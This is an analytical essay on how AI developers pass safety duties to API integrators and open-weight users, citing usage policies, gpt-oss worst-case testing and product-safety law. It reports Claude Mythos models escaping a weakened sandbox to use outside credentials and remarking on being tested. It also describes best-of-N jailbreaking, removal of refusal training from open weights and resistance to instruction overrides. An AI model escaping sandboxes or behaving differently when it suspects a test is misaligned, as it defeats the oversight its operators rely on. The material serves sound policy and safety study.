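OpenAI used to check applications itself. Its changelog records that in October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and that about two weeks later it dropped the registration of applications and relied on monitoring instead. This spared developers a delay, but OpenAI lost its routine way of learning about a product before launch. The November 2026 policy requires prior approval for national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses, and for intermediary platforms that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. A business that only builds a model into its own application doesn't count as such a platform.

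Both companies can cut off customers who break the rules, and OpenAI reserves the right to audit those that serve minors. OpenAI also gives API customers a financial reason to keep safety features on. It promises to cover them against claims that an output infringes intellectual property, unless they disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. The promise doesn't cover a claim by a patient who received a wrong dose. Under OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which have since been replaced, customers had to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sued over their application.

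### Hazards that the developer names and hands over

Some of these duties concern hazards that the model's developer has already described. In March 2026, OpenAI published safety policies, written as prompts, that integrators can use to protect teenagers from content such as graphic violence, dangerous challenges and romantic roleplay. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026), OpenAI intended them as a starting point and didn't guarantee that they would keep teenagers safe. They also don't reflect all of OpenAI's internal safeguards. An integrator that adopts every policy may therefore still protect teenagers less well than OpenAI's own app does, and it must judge for itself what more its duty to take reasonable steps requires.

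OpenAI's treatment of medicine is less consistent. The service terms state that its services "are not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". Yet the usage policies list medicine among the areas where high-stakes actions need human review. OpenAI also sells a version of ChatGPT for healthcare, so it evidently expects some medical use. It tells users of that version to verify the information and exercise their own professional judgement, and forbids them from analysing medical images with it. A hospital can follow the ban on images without knowing the model's error rate. Verification is harder, because a clinician has to spend time checking every answer against another source.

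The risks of agents, which carry out tasks through software tools, are even harder to hand over. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as its general-use Fable 5.2, but with looser safeguards on hacking and biology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested it in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. In most scenarios, the model could complete the task only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

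Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. It also found more frequent remarks about possibly being tested in the new models' outputs than in those of its other recent models, which makes the new models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Anthropic therefore knows that the model sometimes leaves a weak sandbox, and its usage policy makes customers responsible for what their agents do. Customers can usefully build a stronger sandbox and give the agent fewer passwords. But the fall from 39% to 3.1% between June and November came from changes to the model, which no customer could have made. Customers also cannot use most of Anthropic's methods for dealing with the remaining uncertainty, such as monitoring during training and interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings).

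### Who can see what

Suppose a hospital ward's assistant sends the model a question about the largest safe dose of a sedative. The developer usually receives little more than the question, which could come from a nurse, a student or a poisoner. The developer also can't tell whether anyone checked the answer or what happened to the patient. The integrator knows that the question came from a ward and who will check the answer.

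The developer can compare requests from many customers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of working, the probability that at least one of 300 would work is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A filter that judges each request separately can miss the pattern, which is obvious across all 300. Anthropic adds that larger campaigns of espionage or data extortion also become visible only across many requests. An integrator could notice 300 variations in its own product, but if the attacker spread them evenly over 30 different integrators' products, each integrator would see only ten.

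Integrators also have little say over the developer's safeguards. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* points out that Anthropic, not the customer, sets the scope and sensitivity of its guardrails. When Fable's filters block a request on hacking or biology, an older model answers instead. Jacobs wrote in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* that Fable 5 made this switch silently.

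At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the filters on average, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. An integrator whose product deals with biology may therefore need to test two models, and the boundary between them changes whenever Anthropic adjusts a filter.

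Even without access to the weights, an integrator can run thousands of trial questions through the finished product, add filters, remove a feature, buy from another developer or decide not to sell the product. Forrester advises businesses to run their own guardrails for anything they want to detect or prevent. The integrator can learn from trials how often the ward assistant suggests a wrong dose, but it will find it much harder to learn why, or whether the next version of the model will make the same mistakes.

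### Cloud hosts and zero retention

A cloud host or a privacy clause can prevent a model's developer from seeing much of how customers use it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. InfoQ (2026) reports that before Fable 5, prompts and outputs on Bedrock stayed within AWS and the model's developer never saw them, which helped the service pass customers' legal and security reviews. Some businesses have a zero-data-retention arrangement, under which nobody keeps their prompts and outputs once the model has answered.

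In June 2026 Anthropic ended these arrangements for its strongest models. Its *Covered Models* lists the Fable and Mythos models and sets a default retention period of at least 30 days on every platform. Automated systems assess the retained data. Staff can read a conversation only through a controlled route, for example after those systems have flagged it, and every access is logged.

Accounts of where the data goes have differed. In June, InfoQ quoted an AWS warning that the data of customers who opted in would leave AWS's "data and security boundary". Anthropic now says that data retained through Bedrock stays in AWS. The difference matters legally to customers such as hospitals. It could also affect safety, because Anthropic can look for an attack spread over several clouds only if its monitoring covers the data in each.

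Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Anthropic backed away from its data retention requirement when it launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, after businesses complained that the rule made the models difficult to use with sensitive information. Anthropic now offers eligible customers zero retention for their internal applications until it introduces Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that combines automated monitoring with the option to keep the retained data in cloud storage the customer controls. Anthropic's page limits the temporary offer to the Fable models, although Willing's headline also mentions Mythos.

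The real-time filters still run under this offer, but Anthropic gives up the ability to study stored requests together, which was its reason for requiring retention. It probably considers the eligible customers unlikely to attack anyone, which is plausible for a bank's internal software, and has probably also accepted some extra risk to keep their business.

Privacy and oversight conflict in OpenAI's rules for children too. OpenAI tells integrators not to process the personal data of children under 13 without setting up zero data retention. This stops OpenAI from storing the children's conversations, but it presumably also leaves the company with no record to check for signs of grooming or self-harm, so the youngest users depend most on the integrator's own monitoring.

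### Fewer safeguards for vetted customers

Filters that block attackers also hinder people who defend networks. In April 2026 Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview with selected organisations through Project Glasswing to help them strengthen their software against AI-assisted attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) called the model its most capable to date. Engadget names Apple and NVIDIA among the partners, and Jacobs puts the number of organisations at about 150. He writes that by June users had reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems.

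Anthropic then began to release each new model of this class in two forms. In June it gave a small number of trusted partners Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, and gave everyone else Fable 5, which blocks high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Later in the summer it did the same with Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, limiting direct access to Mythos 5.1 to "vetted individuals and organizations". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was planning a more standardised access programme but had no clear timeline. By November organisations could apply through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program.

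OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme, with its staged access to Astra's most advanced cyber functions, serves a similar purpose.

Anthropic's usage policy only outlines what vetting involves, because each programme has its own eligibility criteria. Under the general rules on security work, approved customers must still own or operate the system they test, have the owner's authorisation, or work within an authorised bug bounty or vulnerability disclosure policy. The 30-day retention rule also applies to Mythos. OpenAI grants exceptions to its usage policies after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's compliance commitments. Each exception covers only that partner and use.

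Such checks can establish who a customer is and what it plans to do, but, as with Astra, they don't protect against a stolen account. Monitoring helps only if it can distinguish an attack from authorised testing, and the two can look alike from outside.

Anthropic also offers Claude Enterprise customers outside the cyber programme more limited access to Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, which scans code for flaws, monitors changes and tracks whether findings have been fixed. This gives more businesses the defensive benefit without letting them give the model any task they like. An intruder who took over such an account could do less with it, but could still steal a valuable list of unfixed flaws.

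### People outside the programme

Early access helps outsiders when a partner repairs software they use. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Help Net Security that each round of work with Claude models has left fewer and subtler bugs to find in the Firefox browser. Anyone who installs Firefox's updates benefits from those repairs without applying to Anthropic for access.

A small water company with 15-year-old control software is in a worse position. The supplier may no longer maintain the software, and the company may have no security staff to apply for access. Even if a Glasswing partner fixes a common product it uses, the water company still has to install the fix. Axios reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to turn a publicly known flaw in the core of Windows into a working attack. If the company takes three weeks to install updates, an attacker with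 a comparable model has nearly a thousand times that long to develop one.

Anthropic's access limits help protect the water company by making it harder for an attacker to get such a model. But they apply only to Anthropic's models, so they give defenders time only until someone else releases a similar model with weaker controls. The company benefits from that time only if it has the money and staff to repair its systems, and no contract covers those repairs because the company never signed one.

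### Customers who change the model

Some customers also modify the models they use. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, define a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another company's model through further training, scaffolding or other techniques. Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in steps. The definition therefore includes integrators who build agents without changing the weights, but excludes customers who use a model as it is.

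A downstream developer can raise risk, even without intending harm, by making the model more capable or weakening its safety features. For example, a drug company that trains a model to plan laboratory work may also make it more useful to someone planning a biological attack. The company may lack the access or information to notice this, and the original developer can't foresee every modification.

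Williams and colleagues compare three policies, with the European Union and the United Kingdom in mind:

- Governments could regulate downstream developers directly, for example by requiring them to test modified models for dangerous new capabilities and to report incidents. But there are a great many of these developers around the world, and the burden could fall hardest on small ones.
- Governments could make the original developer responsible for limiting risky modifications. Original developers are generally well resourced, but they won't stop every dangerous change and may forbid harmless ones to be safe.
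- Governments could add no new regulation, and instead clarify how the law of compensation applies or publish voluntary guidance. This keeps the rules narrow but may not reduce the risk enough.

They recommend voluntary guidance for both original and downstream developers, and they want any rules for original developers to cover the risks from modification. They would add targeted duties for downstream developers where those developers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

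Relying on the original developer seems right for further training through an API, because the modified model stays on the developer's or host's computers. The developer can screen the training data, test the result and refuse to serve it, none of which it can do with a downloaded copy. The case for relying on the developer is weaker for scaffolding, because the customer usually runs that software on its own machines and the developer sees only the requests the software sends. A direct duty on the customer to test would make more sense for powerful agents built with scaffolding, as long as the developer gave the customer enough information to design a useful test.

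### Should the duty fall on whoever is nearest the use?

The usage policies mostly follow the principle that whoever puts the model to a particular use should make that use safe. There is a good case for this, because the integrator chose the use, earns money from it and knows the setting. It can often prevent a harm with less effort than the developer, which would have to study thousands of products to do the same work.

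The principle works well in Anthropic's rule for machines. For example, an integrator who connects the model to a pump that delivers a drug to a patient can build a maximum dose into the pump, so that it won't deliver more, whatever the model outputs. The integrator doesn't need to know how Anthropic trained the model or how often the model makes mistakes.

Human review depends more on the integrator's resources. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant makes 10,000 dose suggestions a day across a group of hospitals and that one in 200 is dangerous. Reviewers who catch 90% of the 50 dangerous suggestions miss five. At 30 seconds each, the reviews take about 83 hours a day, which requires ten full-time staff. An integrator in a competitive market will be tempted to employ three and have them work faster. If a new version of the model then doubles the error rate, the reviewers may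 not notice for some time, because 99 in 100 suggestions still look fine.

An integrator has hardly any control over other risks, even though it is close to where the model is used. It can't make the model more resistant to jailbreaks, reduce the model's tendency to leave a sandbox, or recognise an attack spread across many companies' products. A contract that makes the integrator responsible for these risks may give the developer a claim for breach after an accident, but it doesn't make the accident less likely.

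One partly correct defense of the principle is that responsibility gives integrators a reason to demand better information and tools. Large customers have bargaining power, as Anthropic's retreat on data retention shows. But in that dispute they used it to limit what Anthropic could see, because their most immediate worry was the confidentiality of their own data. A five-person company can't bargain like this, and the people an attacker might harm through its product have no part in the negotiations.

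The duty would work better if it fell on whoever controls each safeguard. An integrator can reasonably answer for the pump's dose limit and the training of its reviewers. The developer has to answer for the model's behaviour and for detecting misuse across customers, and it should tell integrators when an update changes the error rate their reviewers have to deal with.

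## What is left to others when model weights are released?

If whoever controls a safeguard should be responsible for it, an open-weight release makes the people who download the model responsible for nearly all safeguards, because the developer can't monitor, update or recall their copies. The developer is still responsible for what it does before the release, when it chooses what the model learns, tests it, and decides whether to publish it.

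In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tested how fully users could remove the refusal training from gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, while the model kept its general abilities.

Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning further training damaged a model's safety behaviour and standard tests often missed the change. A firm that trains a downloaded model on medical records could remove some of the model's refusals without noticing. Their later article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts thousands of models whose safeguards were deliberately removed, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss.

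### The questions OpenAI asked about gpt-oss

The release of gpt-oss is probably the best-documented case of a company deciding whether to publish weights. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, fits on a single data-centre graphics processor, and the smaller, gpt-oss-20b, runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model, in its default form, stayed below the indicative thresholds for High capability in all three categories OpenAI tracks.

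Attackers don't have to leave a model in its default form, so OpenAI asked two more questions:

- Could an attacker train gpt-oss-120b further until it reached High capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity?
- Would the release significantly advance the dangerous biological abilities of open-weight models?

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which reviews OpenAI's test results before a launch, considered the first question and concluded that the model stayed below High even after OpenAI had trained it as an attacker might. OpenAI also answered no to the second question.

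A different answer to the first question would have created a problem for OpenAI, which requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model. It is hard to see what safeguards would be adequate when anyone can remove the model's refusals and nobody can monitor its use.

### What the worst-case study found

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and at least $1 million of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They played this attacker themselves, using OpenAI's own training methods. They trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b to do as well as possible on biology and another on hacking. They compared both copies with o3, a closed OpenAI model. They also compared the biology copy with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

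The table combines results from the study and the model card.

| Test | Expert score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on biological threats | About 20% | The biology copy scored above the experts |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | All models scored higher |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 63% (strong individual), 80% (consensus) | All models scored between the two |
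| Errors in published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 42% (median) | All models scored lower |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% (strong individual) | All models scored lower |
| Professional hacking challenges | None | The hacking copy scored three points below o3 |
| Attacks on a simulated network | None | No model succeeded without help |

OpenAI had already rated o3 below High, so a copy that did no better than o3 should be below High too. The biology copy beat o3 by one point on laboratory know-how and did worse on the other internal biology tests. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model.

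The argument depends on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly. According to METR, which reviewed the study, o3 had beaten the expert score on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the rating may have depended heavily on that one test. A reviewer suggested dropping ProtocolQA because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying no other test gave the same signal. OpenAI also added TroubleshootingBench, whose protocols aren't available online, and o3 scored below the experts on it too.

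The study also has a discouraging result about changes to training data, the safeguards that an attacker would find hardest to remove. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount of some other biological material. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had seen more of that material, though it should have done worse if the changes had worked well.

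OpenAI's evidence on the second question changed during the review. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, and then Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot AI released Kimi K2. OpenAI concluded that, given the advances in these newer models, gpt-oss would not move the frontier significantly. A month or two earlier, with only DeepSeek's model for comparison, the same weights might have looked like a larger step.

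Wallace and colleagues describe the result a little more cautiously than the model card does. The copy they trained for biology was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, and they thought the release might add a small amount of biological risk. But they had not given the Chinese models the same malicious training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models.

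### METR's review

Before the release, three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) commented on the methods and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked as highly urgent.

METR made 17 of these recommendations. OpenAI counts nine of them as adopted, while METR's table lists eight. For example, OpenAI ran more robust checks on ProtocolQA and trained the biology copy on protocols with deliberate errors. It adopted five of METR's seven suggestions for drawing out the model's abilities but only two of six for further tests, and it didn't adopt the one safeguard METR proposed.

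METR calls the scope of its review "intentionally narrow". OpenAI invited only recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, addressed the tests or the methods for eliciting dangerous abilities, and would take at most 14 business days to implement. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its report. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study, though METR says its conclusions stayed the same.

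One urgent recommendation was that OpenAI publish clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them. The reviewers could therefore improve the measurements but couldn't check whether the scores supported the finding that the model was below High, which is a serious gap when nobody can reverse the release.

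### What the study could not settle

The study gives a reasonable estimate of the worst that a well-funded attacker could have done in two fields with gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why the estimate might be too low. For instance, their training data was fairly small and contained no examples of newly discovered software flaws, and their tools were simple. Others can keep improving the data and tools for as long as copies of the weights exist.

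The attacker in the study also works alone. METR mentions a case that its review didn't cover, in which a biology start-up retrains the model extensively for honest purposes and publishes the new weights. A malicious user could then build on that version. OpenAI can't test what other people will add, and the start-up might not think to test for weapons.

The study also did not cover harms too small for the Preparedness Framework. The model card has some evidence on these. In difficult test conversations about non-violent crime, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers 69% of the time, slightly more often than o4-mini at 66%. But o4-mini runs behind OpenAI's filters and account checks, while a downloaded copy of gpt-oss has only the protections its new operator adds.

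OpenAI writes in the gpt-oss model card that "in some contexts, developers and enterprises will need to implement extra safeguards" to match the protection of its hosted models. It advises integrators not to show users the model's unedited reasoning, which can contain made-up or unsafe material, and not to rely too heavily on their own instructions to the model. In a test where a user tried to override such instructions, gpt-oss-20b resisted 64% of the time and o4-mini 92%. OpenAI suggests that integrators can train the model further to resist the attacks they encounter.

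This advice is useful to a company with engineers and a reason to protect its customers, but it does nothing about a person who downloads the model to misuse it.

### Open-weight releases in 2026

Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, on 10 August 2026. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) presents it as a model for private use on people's own computers. *Optime 30B*, by the Hugging Face user arpecious, reproduces Meta's model card for Muse Glimmer.

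Meta decided that Muse Glimmer was not "Frontier AI", the category its safety framework covers, because it is generally weaker than Muse Spark, the larger model Meta derived it from. Meta assessed it anyway and rated its risk "moderate or lower" for chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. It directly tested only the chemical and biological risk, and inferred the other two ratings from those it had given Muse Spark.

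Muse Glimmer scored 37.0% on a test of virology troubleshooting, compared with 43.5% for Google's Gemma 4 and 48.0% for Kimi K3, a more capable Chinese open-weight model. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to enable new threats. The card reports no test of a maliciously trained copy. This omission matters less for a model so far behind the best open ones, but it leaves Meta with weaker evidence than OpenAI had a year earlier.

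Meta asks more of users than OpenAI did. It strongly recommends running the model inside a larger system with its own guardrails and having a person confirm any irreversible action. It also says that developers should do their own safety tests for their application and language, and that deployers are responsible for assessing and reducing the risks to any people under 18 who may use the product.

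These precautions are sensible, but each company in the chain can leave them to the next. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* (2026), the page for a hosted trial of the model, states that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed the model and refers readers to the developer's model card. A small business that builds on the trial may be the first party in the chain that has to take any of them.

Meta approved Muse Spark as a hosted service in April and released the weights of a version of it in October. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded in April that "layered mitigations and deployment safeguards" had reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level "for release in Meta AI", the company's own assistant. Those deployment safeguards don't come with a downloaded copy, so the April finding can't justify the October release.

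Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) relays a SiliconANGLE report that Meta gave the open version of Muse Spark extra safety training for use outside Meta's own controls. Such training helps with ordinary users, but people can remove it like any other refusal training. The release is also promoted as a model that people can train further, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced software support for further training on the day of the release.

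The licence terms described in Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* do little about misuse. A business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement before it sells access to the model, which protects Meta's income. Meta also kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang gave security and performance as the reasons.

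The French company Mistral published the weights of Large 4 on 29 October and was unusually frank about its risks. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the company concedes that the model could make real cyberattacks easier and says it adapted the safeguards accordingly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that three weeks of extra training before the release also raised the model's coding and cyber-defence scores.

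Mistral's main published evidence of safety is that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, which it claims is the highest rate measured for an open model. Even the unmodified model fails to refuse about one request in 29. Mistral also measured refusals only in the version it published, a flaw that Wallace and colleagues identified in earlier open-weight releases, so the figure no longer applies if an attacker removes the refusal training.

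Much less seems to be public about how Chinese developers judge these risks, although their models lead the open-weight field. Mistral's own model card for Large 4 shows Chinese open models ahead on a widely used index of ability. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, but Özcan and colleagues write that neither company presented a comparable evaluation. They allow that both may have judged their releases safe, but outsiders cannot verify that judgment.

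### Safety tools for people who run the models

Developers also publish separate models that screen another model's inputs and outputs. Meta released the first version of Llama Guard in December 2023. It classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe according to a list of hazards. OpenAI followed in October 2025 with gpt-oss-safeguard, which judges content against a policy that the integrator writes, so a children's game and a medical service can use the same tool with different rules. In August 2026 Mistral added Shieldstral, a small classifier for text and images that the company says outperforms models up to seven times its size.

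An integrator that installs one of these tools still has to choose the rules, pay for the extra computing and decide what happens when the filter flags something.

Neither OpenAI nor Meta seems to have published how many products run these classifiers. The number can't be worked out from download counts, since one download may serve millions of users or none. If, to use invented numbers, 60% of integrators install a filter that stops 90% of the abuse by their customers, the filters would stop 54% of the abuse that passes through integrators' products. They would stop none of the abuse by people who run the model themselves, who are likely to include the most dangerous users.

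Tools that run on a hosting platform don't depend on each user in this way. Özcan and colleagues describe Guardian, a product of the security company Protect AI that scans models for hidden backdoors and similar flaws. Because it works with Hugging Face, it has found problems in thousands of open models, which helps people who would never have run a scan themselves. However, it won't prevent someone from misusing a model without such flaws.

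### Does a small addition to the risk matter?

OpenAI and Meta defended their releases partly by comparing them with models that anyone could already download. If an attacker can get the same help from Kimi K2, withholding gpt-oss protects nobody. It also denies the model to honest users, such as a clinic that can't send patients' data to an outside company.

Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because OpenAI can't intervene once the weights are public. That could equally be a reason to give it less weight, since OpenAI couldn't correct the mistake if the comparison turned out to be wrong.

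Test scores also leave out part of what a release adds. Wallace and colleagues point out that a model may be easier to run or to train further than another with the same score. Muse Glimmer scores below Kimi K3 on all six chemical and biological tests in Meta's table, but it runs on a good home computer. Someone without access to a server could gain more from it than from Kimi K3.

Small increases in risk can also add up to a large one. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 on some test, and the best open model scores 40. A developer releases a model that scores 42 and correctly says that it barely advances the frontier. The next developer compares its model with that one and releases one that scores 44. After ten such releases, the best open model scores 60, although no single release was a significant advance. Wallace and colleagues raise this objection themselves and advise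 developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

OpenAI did use an absolute limit for gpt-oss. The SAG's finding that the model stayed below High doesn't depend on what other companies had released, and a developer that kept to such a limit would have to stop at some point in the series. Developers could also compare every release with the tools available at one fixed date. OpenAI already does something similar when it decides which dangers to track, by asking what people could have done with the tools of about 2021. Against that baseline, the tenth release in the example would be a 20-point step.

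But the limit works only if companies keep to it, and OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a High-capability model without comparable safeguards. If that competitor publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw them, so the reason for relaxing the requirements would be permanent. Wallace and colleagues think even small open models could reach High capability if progress continues at a similar pace. They say safe releases would then probably require new safeguards and more investment in society's defences.

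### Should open models stay behind the frontier?

Özcan and colleagues want common standards to replace each company's own judgement. They criticise OpenAI's test for gpt-oss as a "moving target", tied to an internal framework and made without external oversight. The last criticism is slightly unfair to the outside reviewers, who improved the study, but none of them had the power to stop the release.

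Özcan and colleagues propose that a model become more open as its developer demonstrates more safety. Government AI safety institutes would develop risk thresholds and tests, with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Most models could still be open to everyone. Above a threshold, developers would give the weights only to verified researchers, much as the UK Biobank restricts its medical data, or let researchers work with the model in a controlled environment without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

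The proposal would keep more control with parties that can exercise it. However, one careless or dishonest researcher could make the weights public, which would turn the restricted tier into an open release. A developer in a country that hasn't adopted the standard could also publish a similar model without restrictions. Özcan and colleagues stress international cooperation for this reason, but they also note how differently the existing institutes see their jobs.

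In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Ben Brooks argues against making caution the default. He thinks US companies have drifted into an unspoken agreement to open their weaker models and sell access to their best ones. Meta's treatment of Muse Wonder fits this description. If companies keep doing this, he warns, businesses and public agencies will depend on a few firms for technology they can't inspect or adapt. Open models let an auditor look for hidden flaws, a hospital adapt the model to its own work, and a small firm keep its data on its own machines.

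Brooks admits that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw, but he regards risk management as a shared task. Banks can block suspicious payments, security companies can repair software, and laboratories that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous sequences. He would permit open models by default and restrict one only if there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce.

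The argument that preventing misuse is a shared task is strongest where another party already controls something an attacker needs. Someone planning a biological attack needs materials as well as instructions, and a DNA supplier can refuse an order whatever model the customer used. The argument is weaker for hacking, where prevention depends on every organisation with outdated software, many of which don't know that anyone expects them to act.

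The demand for evidence also suits closed models better than open ones, because a developer can restrict a hosted model the same day it turns out to be dangerous. With an open model, the clearest evidence may come from an attack that uses a copy nobody can recall. Brooks wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". That is no longer a safe assumption, at least for hacking, because about a year later OpenAI's Astra found and used two unreported software flaws.

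The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Brooks would, if necessary, require frontier developers to obtain outside evaluations before a release, share the findings with government institutes, and document a decision that accounts for foreseeable risks. Özcan and colleagues would want the same. The two sides mainly disagree about what should happen when the evaluations are inconclusive. Brooks would allow the release, while Özcan and colleagues would hold it back until the developer had shown that it was safe.

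Keeping open models some distance behind the frontier gives everyone else advance notice of what those models will soon be able to do, because the strongest closed models can already do it. Neither side discusses this advantage much. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models lagged the best closed ones by about five to 22 months, depending on the task. If that lag still held, open models would match Astra's hacking abilities between early 2027 and mid-2028, and the water company with 15-year-old control software would have until then to replace it.

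## When may a manufacturer leave a known hazard for the buyer to control?

Product-safety law has dealt with risks passed to buyers for much longer than AI companies have. Machines, medical devices and vehicles are all sold with hazards their makers know about, and legislators and courts have had to decide when a maker may rely on the buyer to control those hazards. European safety rules mostly address this before the sale, by setting the order in which the maker must choose its safety measures, while American courts mostly address it after an injury, by asking whether the maker should have sold a safer design.

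### Design first, then guards, then information

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires a manufacturer to assess a machine's risks and then apply three principles "in the order given":

- Eliminate hazards or, if that isn't possible, minimise the risks through the machine's design and construction.
- Take protective measures against the risks that remain.
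- Inform users of the residual risks, and tell them whether they need particular training or protective equipment.

This ranking is much the same as the safety profession's hierarchy of controls, but here manufacturers are legally required to follow it. A manufacturer that could have fitted a guard to a press breaks the law if it prints a warning instead. *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023), published by the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives 20 January 2027 as the date the new rules become mandatory. The 2006 directive they replace sets the same order of precedence, so manufacturers already have to follow it.

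Annex I of the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation sets nearly the same order, and its protective measures can include alarms. ISO 12100, the general international standard for machine safety, calls this order the three-step method. The 2010 edition lists the user's own precautions, such as supervision and protective equipment, separately from the designer's three steps. A designer who tells a factory to supply gloves is still responsible for a sharp edge that the designer could have removed.

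Manufacturers can't avoid following this order by forbidding dangerous behaviour in the manual. The Machinery Regulation requires them to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which includes anything that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". If workers will predictably reach into a press to straighten a crooked piece of metal, the manufacturer has to design for that. Where the circumstances and risks call for it, a machine's control system must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to cause a dangerous situation.

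The European Union also limits how much a manufacturer can ask of operators. Designers must avoid making operators concentrate on monitoring for long periods, and must make guards that aren't easy to bypass. They can add an emergency stop to back up other safeguards, but not to replace them. The manufacturer must supply any special equipment users need to test or operate the machine safely.

The phrase "if that is not possible" is the weak point, because the Regulation doesn't specify how expensive or inconvenient a safer design must be before it counts as impossible. If the state of the art prevents a manufacturer from fully meeting some requirements, the Regulation requires it to come as close as it can, which leaves it some room for judgement.

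Accident records provide a check on that judgement. Suppose manufacturers of some kind of saw rely on users' training and protective gloves to control a risk, and similar serious injuries keep happening. If the European Commission finds that these saws present a serious inherent risk, the injuries are grounds for adding the saws to a list of machines that face stricter assessment before sale. Manufacturers would then have less freedom to judge their own products.

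### Does a warning reduce the risk?

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, also ranks safety information last among risk controls. For several years, though, manufacturers and European authorities disagreed about whether such information reduces risk at all.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that nurses set a dangerous dose ten times in every 10,000 uses of an infusion pump. The manufacturer adds an alarm, which cuts this to four. It then writes in the manual that a colleague must check every setting, which it expects to cut the figure to one. The manufacturer has to decide whether to record the residual risk as four or one in 10,000.

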